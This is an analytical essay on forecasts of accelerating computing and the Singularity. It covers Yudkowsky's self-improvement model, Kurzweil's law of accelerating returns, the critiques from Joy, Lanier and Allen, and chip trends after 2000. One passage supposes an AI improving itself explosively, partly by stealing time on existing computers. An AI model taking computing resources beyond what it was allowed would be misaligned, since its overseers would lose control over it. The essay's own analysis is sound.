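Ten years later Yudkowsky offered an explanation for the steady doubling time, during an online debate with Hanson in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he considered the objection that Moore's law already included feedback, since chip engineers used computers. He imagined Intel's engineers working either with computers from 1998 or with computers from 2018, sealed in boxes so that the engineers could use them but not copy them. He guessed that a doubling would take perhaps nineteen months in the first case and seventeen in the second, instead of eighteen. He thought that the computers on their desks were not what limited the engineers, and that Intel probably spent much less on these computers than on salaries and factories.

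One reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware and so could not design the next one. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together at a bearable cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be an exception. Another reader thought the real difficulty was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. Nobody in the exchange had figures from Intel, but all of them were trying to explain why enormous gains in the engineers' computers had not made the doubling time collapse.

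Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed. Chips six doublings ahead would make the engineers 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up 64-fold. The historical record fits both this model and ordinary exponential growth, because as long as human brains run at a constant speed, a doubling every eighteen months of calendar time is also a doubling every eighteen months of the researchers' own time.

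To get the full effect, Yudkowsky had to assume that customers, investors and everyone else also run on the chips and speed up with them, and that robotics provides sensors and manipulators to match. If these improve more slowly, he wrote, their speed should replace the speed of thought in the equation. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and objected that it left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models.

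A small calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that faster thinking cannot shorten a fixed share of each two-year doubling, such as the time spent building a factory or waiting for an experiment.

| Share that keeps its calendar length | Shortest possible doubling | Time for ten doublings, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | No minimum | 4 years |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 5.6 years |
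| 25% | 6 months | 8 years |
| 50% | 12 months | 12 years |
| All of it | 24 months | 20 years |

If even 10 percent of the time for each doubling goes into factories and experiments, growth no longer becomes infinite. It eventually becomes exponential again, with a doubling every 2.4 months. That is still ten times as fast as Moore's law, so Yudkowsky's argument can be mathematically wrong and still imply very rapid change. If the share is half, growth is closer to the fastest rates people claimed for the 1990s. The chip industry's two- and three-year cycles included a great deal of such work, but nobody in these exchanges measured the share.

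### Harder doublings and physical limits

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that each doubling takes as much work as the last. Suppose instead that each takes *r* times as much. The machines are twice as fast each time, so each interval is *r*/2 times as long as the one before, and the series adds up to 4/(2 − *r*) years:

- If *r* = 1, the total is Yudkowsky's four years.
- If *r* = 1.5, it is eight years, and if *r* = 1.8, it is twenty.
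- If *r* = 2, the additional work exactly cancels the additional speed. Every doubling takes two years, and Moore's law continues as before.
- If *r* is greater than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even with machines doing the research.

*r* was probably above 1, because chip makers kept to their schedule only by spending more and more on research. It was probably also well below 2. For *r* to be 2 while doublings took two years, research effort would have had to double every two years. If spending had grown that fast for thirty years to reach the $20 to $30 billion a year that Moore gave, the whole industry would have spent less than a million dollars in 1965, which is far too little. So if research spending is a fair measure of the work, and if future doublings get harder no faster than past ones did, this assumption alone does not stop the runaway.

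Spending may even exaggerate how quickly the work became harder. Yudkowsky remarked that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because some steps have to wait for others. A company that doubles its staff therefore gets less than twice the progress, whereas researchers who think twice as fast also finish the steps that must be done in order in half the time. Solomonoff added in an afterthought to his paper that human scientists share ideas through speech, which is slow, and have poor access to one another's unspoken concepts. The parts of one large machine could exchange everything in detail, so he expected a machine *n* times as large to produce much more than *n* times as much science.

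Past doublings are a less reliable guide near a physical limit. Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, accepted that such a limit exists, since nobody can do infinite computation in a finite time. He distinguished limits from delays. If chip progress would have stalled for ten years until human researchers made a breakthrough, researchers running 1,000 times as fast would do the same work in under four days. Faster thinking cannot overcome a true limit, but he thought the ultimate limits were a long way off.

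A physical limit on speed has little effect on when the acceleration occurs, since the first few doublings take most of the time. In the stepwise version, the machines become 16 times as fast as people after three years and nine months of the four. Whether the limit is 16 times human speed or a million times changes the date by less than three months, but it greatly affects what exists at the end. A world with researchers 16 times as fast as people might still be recognisable to an economist of the 1990s, and Vinge's claim that the old models would cease to apply requires much more than that.

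### Faster minds and better minds

All these calculations concern speed. Vinge thought speed alone would produce only what he called weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running faster. He asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (December 1996), Yudkowsky quoted his own essay's definition of smartness, which depends on what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend, not on operations per second. His series of shrinking intervals therefore left out the kind of improvement he considered most important.

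By 2008 Yudkowsky himself called the scenario of engineers running on their own chips unrealistic, and complained that it avoided the hard part of the subject by making minds faster but not smarter. He noted that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, yet cannot do in four years what a person does in one. He also called Moore's law a "red herring" and denied that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. He has since declared everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete, including the essay.

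Yudkowsky kept the idea of feedback but applied it to intelligence instead of chips. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compared this feedback with the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction depends on the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to, written *k* (a different quantity from the growth rate above). It grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if *k* is below 1. In the reactor of December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. The equivalent question for AI is how much further a mind can improve using the ability it gained from its last improvement.

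Yudkowsky sketched three possible answers. Returns might shrink so quickly that self-improvement fizzles out, because a linear gain in performance usually takes exponentially more computing. Moore's law would then break down too, since faster chips would accomplish too little to pay for new factories. Or *k* might stay slightly above 1, as it seems to have done for the world economy, and AI would gradually raise the rate of growth. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In the third case, *k* is far above 1 and an AI improves itself explosively. Yudkowsky supported this case by arguing that human ancestors gained a great deal of mental ability without needing exponentially more evolution.

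The third case also avoids the problem of the factories, because an AI might become much more capable before anyone makes a new chip, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers. But this case could not be used to forecast a date, because nobody had a record of software improving itself from which to calculate a doubling time. Yudkowsky listed the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably cannot.

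## Ray Kurzweil's accelerating returns and the public debate of 2000

Vinge and Yudkowsky expected the doubling time to shrink once machines did the research. Kurzweil thought it had already been shrinking for a century, because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He had invented the first reading machine for the blind, and he originally studied trends to time his product releases. He presented his "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out data, equations and dates for it.

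### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies: the electromechanical calculators that processed the US censuses of 1890 and 1900, the relays of a British code-breaking machine in the Second World War, the vacuum tubes of the computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the separate transistors of the machines used in the first space launches, and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

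Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, and another technology takes over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. Ordinary chips are flat, whereas the brain makes up for its slow signals by computing throughout its volume at once.

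On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upward. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he thought it was doubling every year. Moravec had found the same upward curve in his chart of 150 machines.

Kurzweil overstated how much shrinking transistors speeds them up when he explained his one-year doubling time for computing power. He wrote that engineers put twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months and that the circuits also run twice as fast, which quadruples computing power in two years. But by Dennard's rule each transistor becomes only 1.43 times as fast, so computing power doubles every 16 months rather than every 12.

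He summarised the whole curve in a formula, where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *Y*:

log<sub>10</sub> *S* = 6 × 3.4<sup>(*Y* − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

The slope of this curve gives the doubling time at any date.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14.5 months |
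| 2023 | 10<sup>16</sup> | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 months |

### Which assumption makes the growth accelerate

Kurzweil also offered a model of why the curve bends. The clearest version is *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his next book on the subject. Let *V* be the speed of computing per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With the constants gathered into *k* and *g*, the argument runs as follows:

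- Speed is proportional to knowledge, so *V* and *W* grow together.
- Engineers use computers to design computers, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed: d*W*/d*t* = *kW*.
- The solution is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/*k* that never changes.
- Now suppose that spending on computing, *N*, also grows exponentially, as e<sup>*gt*</sup>, and that knowledge grows in proportion to spending times speed: d*W*/d*t* = *k*e<sup>*gt*</sup>*W*.
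- The solution is *W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> exp[(*k*/*g*)(e<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1)], an exponential inside an exponential. The growth rate itself now rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

The acceleration in Kurzweil's model therefore comes entirely from his assumption about spending, not from computers helping to design computers. Faster computers increase the absolute gain in knowledge, but this by itself keeps the percentage growth rate constant. In Yudkowsky's model, the percentage rate rises with computing speed because the researchers run on the chips they design.

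The final formula in the 2001 essay contains a mathematical slip. It raises an exponential of *t* to a power proportional to *t*, which gives an exponential of *t*<sup>2</sup>. Its growth rate therefore rises linearly, although Kurzweil called the formula a double exponential. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

A more serious problem is that the model conflicts with Kurzweil's own numbers. It makes the growth rate proportional to spending on computing, and in his fitted formula the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. Spending should therefore also have risen 3.4-fold, or 1.2 percent a year. In 2005 Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, so the model implies that the world was spending about $300 billion a year in 1905, when the industry consisted of calculating machines. Spending actually rose far more than that, while the doubling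 time fell only from about four years to one. This contradicts a law in which resources drive the acceleration, and suggests that each doubling took much more money and knowledge than the one before, as Moore's figures for research spending also indicate.

The appendix has a second derivation that does not depend on outside spending. Kurzweil argued that a network of *n* users is worth about *n* × log *n*, since each user gains a little as the network grows. If knowledge works like such a network, then d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*, which also gives double exponential growth. Since two unrelated mechanisms can produce the same shape of curve, fitting the curve to data cannot show that either one is at work.

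Kurzweil also considered stronger feedback, including d*W*/d*t* = *W*<sup>2</sup>, which has the same form as the continuous version of Yudkowsky's argument and reaches infinity at a definite time. He rejected it because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the data fit a double exponential. His Singularity therefore remains finite, and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

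### A brain for $1,000, human-level AI and the Singularity

Like Bostrom, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting events at the connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, which he called "conservatively high", was 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure and about a twelfth of Bostrom's unrounded one. Kurzweil assumed twice Bostrom's signalling rate, which was itself probably much too high, but only a fifth as many connections.

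Kurzweil gave two dates for a $1,000 computer of this power in the same essay, "around the year 2023" in his list of results and "around 2020" later, where he said the date was in line with his earlier predictions. In a 2001 Edge talk called *The Singularity*, he said about twenty years, or about 2021. By 2005 he had halved his figure for the brain to 10<sup>16</sup>, the power he thought necessary to reproduce what each region of the brain does. The date stayed at 2023 because, at the growth rate in his formula, halving the figure brings the date forward by less than a year.

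The appendix gives 10<sup>19</sup> for a simulation that follows the details of every neuron and connection. Kurzweil wrote that even very different brain estimates would move his dates by relatively few years, and in his formula this thousandfold increase delays them by only eight or nine. With a fixed two-year doubling time, the delay would be twenty years.

The next table compares Kurzweil's formula with constant doubling times, starting from his figure of 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000. The last column is for 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second, his estimate for ten billion human brains.

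| Growth after 2000 | One brain for $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's accelerating formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 2023 | 2056 |
| Doubling every 14.5 months | 2028 | 2068 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 2034 | 2084 |
| Doubling every 24 months | 2046 | 2112 |

Steady doubling every year, which is about as fast as the quickest rates claimed for the late 1990s, gives the same date for a single brain without any acceleration. Acceleration matters more for the later date, which it brings forward by 19 years compared with growth held at the formula's rate for 2000.

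There is some doubt about what kind of calculation the curve measures. Kurzweil noted that his data from 2000 onward assume special circuits for neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors. He equated that factor with about six years. Yet his formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000, only a few times the 1,000 MIPS of an ordinary computer that year, so it is unclear whether his dates include the factor. If they do, a conventional computer would reach his figure for the brain around 2029.

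Kurzweil separated the hardware date from the date of human-level AI because he considered the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In the 1980s he had expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In the Edge talk he said this would happen within thirty years, possibly much sooner, and placed the Singularity just before mid-century. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) settled on 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the Singularity, the point at which he expected people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence. The 2029 date makes his delay *L* between affordable hardware and the software to use it six years.

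Kurzweil also expected machine intelligence to be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before the middle of the century. He probably reasoned that by 2049 $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains, and a trillion dollars a year would buy a billion such machines.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his 2045 date for the singularity and said the world was on schedule to meet it. According to the publisher's summary of the book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Kurzweil cited as evidence large language models such as GPT-4, which write essays and computer code, and programs that had mastered Go and passed bar exams.

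### Testing the curve

*The Singularity Is Nearer* also contains a figure that can be used to test Kurzweil's claim of acceleration. He reports that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. Over roughly 18 years, that is a doubling every 16 months. His formula predicts a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023, with the doubling time falling from almost 14 months to 11. Computing became much cheaper, but the doubling time was longer than in his formula and did not shrink as predicted.

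The chart of computing per dollar in Kurzweil's new book runs from 1939 to 2023 and leaves out the electromechanical machines of the early twentieth century. He now describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas in the 2001 essay he emphasised that the line was not straight. The bend in the 2001 chart may have come mostly from joining a period of slow electromechanical growth to one of faster electronic growth, which would be a single change of slope rather than a growth rate that keeps rising.

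In interviews, Kurzweil sometimes claimed faster growth than his published formula gives. ACM Ubiquity (2006) quotes him as saying that information technology doubles its power every year and would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a 34-million-fold increase, and his formula gives about 70 million.

Critics objected early to how Kurzweil chose his data. The computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier spoke right after Kurzweil at an event in Atlanta in 2000 and saw his slides. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier argued that a pessimist could do the same with space exploration, starting with Sputnik and Apollo and ending with the recent failures of Mars missions, and conclude that it would soon stop. He added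 that in the 1960s one could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement as a curve of moral progress heading for a singularity around 1969.

This objection is strongest against Kurzweil's charts of history in general. He claimed that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have reached that figure by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800 years. Neither number means much without a unit of progress. Kurzweil's unit was the "paradigm shift", and his examples ranged from the first living cells to the World Wide Web. Someone has to decide which events count, and recent events are easier to remember and to divide into several steps.

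Computing speed per dollar can at least be measured, but it supports a much weaker law. The growth rate in Kurzweil's own fit to the computing data rises 3.4-fold in a century, whereas a rate that doubles every decade rises 1,024-fold.

Lanier also complained that Kurzweil joined unlike technologies into one series, as though a census tabulator and a microprocessor were stages of a single process. Kurzweil's argument depended on joining them, because any one technology reaches a limit and he wanted to know what happens then. The long record gives him some support. Speed per dollar rose by about fourteen powers of ten in a century, through four changes of technology, so the end of one technology need not end the growth. But four changes are a small sample from which to predict that a fifth will arrive on time. Kurzweil's formula also has three adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any gently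 bending curve, so a good fit is weak evidence of what happens beyond the data.

Lanier thought history was full of exponential processes that ended when they ran into a boundary or something else overtook them. Dinosaurs grew larger in an arms race of size, he wrote, but they did not become as large as the universe. Kurzweil agreed about individual technologies and accepted that matter and energy must eventually limit computing too, though not in the 21st century. They disagreed over whether the next technology reliably appears. Kurzweil thought it does, because innovators always have better tools than before and a changing market to serve. That explains why people keep looking for a successor, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one before the old technology stalls.

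### Bill Joy turns the forecast into a warning

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy had met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference in the autumn of 1998 and received part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil meant the book to be hopeful, but Joy thought it understated the dangers.

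Joy had helped design three families of processors, and until 1999 he expected the trend to run into physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single atoms and molecules in place of printed transistors, changed his mind. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) forecast that by 2030 manufacturers would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". He had given the same factor for 2029 in a talk in October 1999.

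Joy's forecast of a millionfold gain in thirty years amounts to twenty doublings at the familiar rate of one every 18 months, so it did not assume that doubling would speed up. Starting from about 1,000 MIPS, it gives 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 2030. That is ten times Moravec's figure for the brain but a twentieth of Kurzweil's, which computers would reach in about 2036 at the same pace.

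Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, whereas a self-copying machine or organism can multiply and get out of control. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, but with the new technologies, knowledge alone might be enough for a small group or even one person to cause mass destruction. Joy also quoted Moravec's prediction that robots would eventually displace people, much as North American mammals displaced most South American marsupials after the two continents joined.

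This argument depends less on machine intelligence than the other forecasts of the period do. If fast computers let people design dangerous organisms cheaply, the threat exists even if no computer ever thinks. The argument still depends on hardware continuing to double, but not on that hardware producing a mind.

Joy's friend Danny Hillis, co-founder of Thinking Machines, told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy's proposal to give up some lines of research, but he often found himself defending Joy's view of what was feasible. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it would take that long at the current rate of progress, but replied that the rate was doubling every decade, so it would take only 25 calendar years. Kurzweil and Joy therefore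 shared a forecast but disagreed about its consequences. Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper account of the debate, presented Joy's warning alongside Kurzweil's "utopian view" of the same machines.

### Lanier on software

Lanier attacked the part of the forecast that both men had accepted. His essay, *One Half a Manifesto*, appeared in November 2000 on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and other thinkers, and *Wired* published it that December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*. Lanier (2000) granted that computing per dollar doubled about every year and a half, and he thought a cheap computer a million times faster than his own might be on sale in about thirty years. But he argued that software had not improved to match, and he called this the "Great Shame of computer science".

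He gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. In 1990 the job took about an hour. In 2000, on a machine that was far better in every respect, it ran all night. He offered several causes:

- Many tasks grow faster than the data they handle. If the work grows with the square of the data, and data and processor speed both increase a thousandfold, the job takes a thousand times as long.
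- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed at which a computer could read them, which made the indexing slower.
- Software is brittle, meaning that a small error can stop the whole program. Large programs also accumulate old code that programmers must work around.
- Faster hardware puts programmers under pressure to release new versions quickly, so they leave problems for whoever comes next.

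Lanier therefore saw no evidence that hardware growth was steep enough to overcome these problems without new ideas. He asked whether bad software was just human error or inherent in software itself, and said that if the forecasts had any credibility, this was the most important question about humanity's future. He joked that if software stayed mediocre while hardware improved, the result would be "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone eventually employed to look after computers.

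Lanier's examples are mostly programs that people write by hand, such as operating systems and user interfaces. He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved, and speech recognition is an exception to this pattern. Kurzweil described training a program on thousands of hours of recorded speech until it recognised words well, after which any other computer could download the result in seconds. Programmers did not have to write all of its rules by hand, so much of Lanier's case applies less to software that learns.

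Lanier anticipated this reply. Some of his colleagues, he wrote, hoped to run a neural network on an ordinary operating system and wait for faster hardware to make it intelligent enough to rewrite that operating system. He answered that in every known example, a part that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon become resistant to drugs, for instance, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. The analogy doesn't prove his point, and Lanier said only that the trade-off between the speed and the extent of change might be inherent.

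Kurzweil responded in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important. His case on software relied mainly on the brain, which he thought researchers could scan to work out how each region computes and then copy the methods. They could begin with thin slices of a frozen brain, and by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells might map a living one from inside. In the Edge talk, he reported that researchers already had detailed mathematical models of several dozen regions. He also expected scanning to improve exponentially. But even with more detailed scans, researchers must still work out which details affect the computation.

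### Paul Allen's "complexity brake"

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that the Singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming" (Allen and Greaves, 2011). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of brain science, which had barely begun.

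They also gave a reason to expect progress to slow. The Dish's *The Pace of Progress* (2011) quotes their account of a "complexity brake," in which understanding the brain gets harder as researchers learn more, because the more closely they look, the more variation they find. In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge always speeds up the growth of further knowledge. If the complexity brake is real, the equation for brain science also needs a term for this slowing, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Neither side had a measure of how much of the brain people understood, so neither could plot its growth over time to settle the question.

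The following week, in *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. The book has a chapter on reverse engineering the brain. One part is headed "The Design of a Brain Region Is Simpler than the Design of a Neuron", and in another Kurzweil argues that most of the brain's details are random. If that is right, the variation that impressed Allen and Greaves is mostly detail that a copy could leave out. Kurzweil also answers "The Criticism from Software" in the book, with separate parts on reliability, productivity and progress in algorithms.

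Others thought less understanding was needed than Allen claimed. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand, including, in principle, a brain. This approach, duplication, requires a scan that captures everything relevant, including the wiring that Modha's rat-scale simulation lacked.

Engineers built the language models that Kurzweil praised in 2024 mainly by the remaining route, training artificial networks on huge amounts of text without first understanding the brain in detail or copying one. That weakens Allen's argument, because slow progress in brain science did not hold these systems back. It also counts against Kurzweil's account of how the software would be developed, since he had called reverse engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario". However, he had listed training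 large neural networks to read as another possibility, and had expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the 2010s.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been more sceptical than Allen in *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. He agreed that machines might one day become superintelligent, but doubted that it would happen before 2045 "or even 2300". He found Kurzweil too willing to extend exponential curves, and thought that progress in transport and energy had slowed. Pressed for a guess, he said human-level AI looked many centuries or millennia away, mainly because researchers could not yet answer much easier questions on which it depended.

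Yudkowsky, who also rejected forecasts of AI based on Moore's law, replied in the comments that Aaronson was making a similar mistake in the other direction. He argued that not knowing how to build something makes it feel distant, and that people felt this way about flight and atomic energy even when each was five years away. This objection also applies to Allen, because the lack of a theory is a good reason to distrust a date of 2029 but does not by itself support a date of 2300.

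### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil often defended his method by pointing to his record. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had described life in 2009, so by 2010 readers could check its predictions. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions and had graded them himself. Science writer John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) reports Kurzweil's grades.

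| Kurzweil's own grade | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 89 |
| Essentially correct, due within a few years | 13 |
| Partially correct | 3 |
| About ten years off | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 |

Counting the top two grades as successes gives 94 percent. Rennie argued that this depended on generous readings. Kurzweil had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, with at least a dozen on and around each person. Even approaching a dozen requires counting phones, music players and chip-enabled credit cards. He had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the eye, and he marked this correct because a few such devices existed. He had also predicted that telephone translation would be in common use, and he cited phone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009.

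One of Kurzweil's disputed predictions, that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, bears directly on his theory of successive technologies. He defended it by claiming that many if not most semiconductors already used vertical stacking. Rennie called such chips a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey, which projected that by 2015 they would make up about 25 percent of the memory market and about 6 percent of the rest.

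A success rate also depends on how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil gets credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use computers to reach libraries and information services, but France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981, and almost three million were in use by 1987. His tally gives a forecast that existing gadgets will become smaller and more popular the same weight as one about a new technology. It also lacks a comparison with someone who simply assumed that visible trends would continue, which a useful score would include.

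Most of the 108 items also concern what people would buy and use, which depends on taste and law as well as the price of computing. They are therefore a poor test of the hardware curve and an even worse test of forecasts about human-level intelligence. Kurzweil did accept a public test of the latter, betting the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would be able to pass as human by 2029.

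## Chips after 2000 measured against the forecasts

In August 2000 Bostrom noted that computing per dollar had grown at the same pace as processor speed and chip density, but that the measures "may come apart in the future". They diverged within a few years, as chip makers kept adding transistors but single processors almost stopped getting faster. Most of the later gains came from chips that do many identical operations at once. Whether a 1990s forecast held therefore depends on which quantity its author chose and on what counts as an operation.

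### Why single processors stopped getting faster

Dennard scaling works only if engineers lower the voltage each time they shrink the transistor. A transistor needs a minimum voltage, called the threshold, to switch on. Engineers can lower the threshold too, but a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off. By the mid-2000s, leakage wasted so much power that engineers could hardly lower the voltage further.

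While voltage fell in proportion to transistor size, each new generation could do about 2.9 times as much switching for the same power. If voltage stays constant, only the capacitance falls, to 0.7 of its previous value, and the same power allows 1.4 times as much switching. Chip makers' actual gains were slightly smaller. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC put the improvement in performance per watt at 2.8 times per generation while voltage was falling and about 1.3 times afterwards.

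Since a chip can shed only so much heat, these figures also limit how much more work each new chip can do. With a new generation every two years, a gain of 1.3 times per generation amounts to a doubling in a little over five years. Clock rates levelled off at a few GHz. If they had kept doubling every 20 months after the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 of late 2000, they would have reached almost 100 GHz by the end of 2010.

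Designers could also do little more to increase the number of instructions a processor ran at the same time, which Hennessy lists among the changes that arrived together. Chip makers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one for about twice the power. Running one core twice as fast usually takes more than twice the power because it also requires a higher voltage.

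Extra cores help only if a program's work can be divided. Under Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work has to run in sequence, *n* cores speed up the program by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). With 64 cores, a program runs 39 times as fast if 1 percent of its work is sequential, but less than nine times as fast if 10 percent is.

| Quantity | Before the break | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single processor | 52% a year, mid-1980s to 2003 | A few percent a year by the late 2010s |
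| Transistors on an Intel processor | Doubling about every 2 years | Doubling about every 3.5 years, 2000–2018 |
| Fastest computer on the TOP500 | Doubling every 14 months, 1993–2000 | Doubling every 17 months, 2005–2020 |

The middle row is based on a chart in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* by Hennessy's co-author Patterson (2023). The chart shows Intel's processors falling behind a two-year doubling in transistor count. By about 2018 they had a fifteenth of the transistors that the doubling implied, a shortfall of almost four doublings since about 2000. Intel introduced new technology nodes every two years until 2014, so part of the early lag probably reflects smaller chips rather than slower shrinking of transistors. Patterson described the slowdown as a change from a doubling every two years to one every ten years, or from 41 percent growth a year to 7 percent.

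The change was less abrupt for whole chips, because they gained cores. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that Intel's processors improved 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, a doubling every 33 months.

Supercomputers slowed least because they had relied on large numbers of processors from the start. Japan's Fugaku, which took the speed record in 2020, ran at about 440,000 trillion FLOP/s, almost 1,600 times the speed of Blue Gene/L in November 2005. It used about 160,000 custom chips and 30 megawatts of power.

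### Graphics processors and shorter numbers

A graphics processor, or GPU, contains many simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data. Its makers designed it to calculate the pixels of an image, but it suits neural networks just as well, because running one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result takes the same multiplications and additions.

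In 2012, the makers of AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the rapid success of deep learning, used two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) compares these cards with a four-core Intel processor available at the time. Each card had a peak speed of 1.6 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, against about 240 billion for the processor. On 64-bit numbers, the usual format in scientific computing, the speeds were 200 billion and 120 billion, so each card's sevenfold advantage depended on using the less exact 32-bit format.

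A floating-point number has a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The circuitry needed to multiply two strings of digits grows with the square of their length. A standard 32-bit number has 24 binary digits, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google, has 8, so its multiplier needs roughly a ninth of the circuitry. Shorter numbers also mean less data to move, which matters even more for energy, since fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes more than 250 times the energy of a 32-bit multiplication. Neural networks lose little accuracy with shorter numbers because their results depend on patterns across many values and hardly at all on any one exact value.

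Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its datacentre chips in 2016 and tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, in 2017. Later chips handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's own 4-bit format can represent only 16 different values, between −6 and 6, and the chip extends their range by applying a shared scale factor to each block of 16 numbers.

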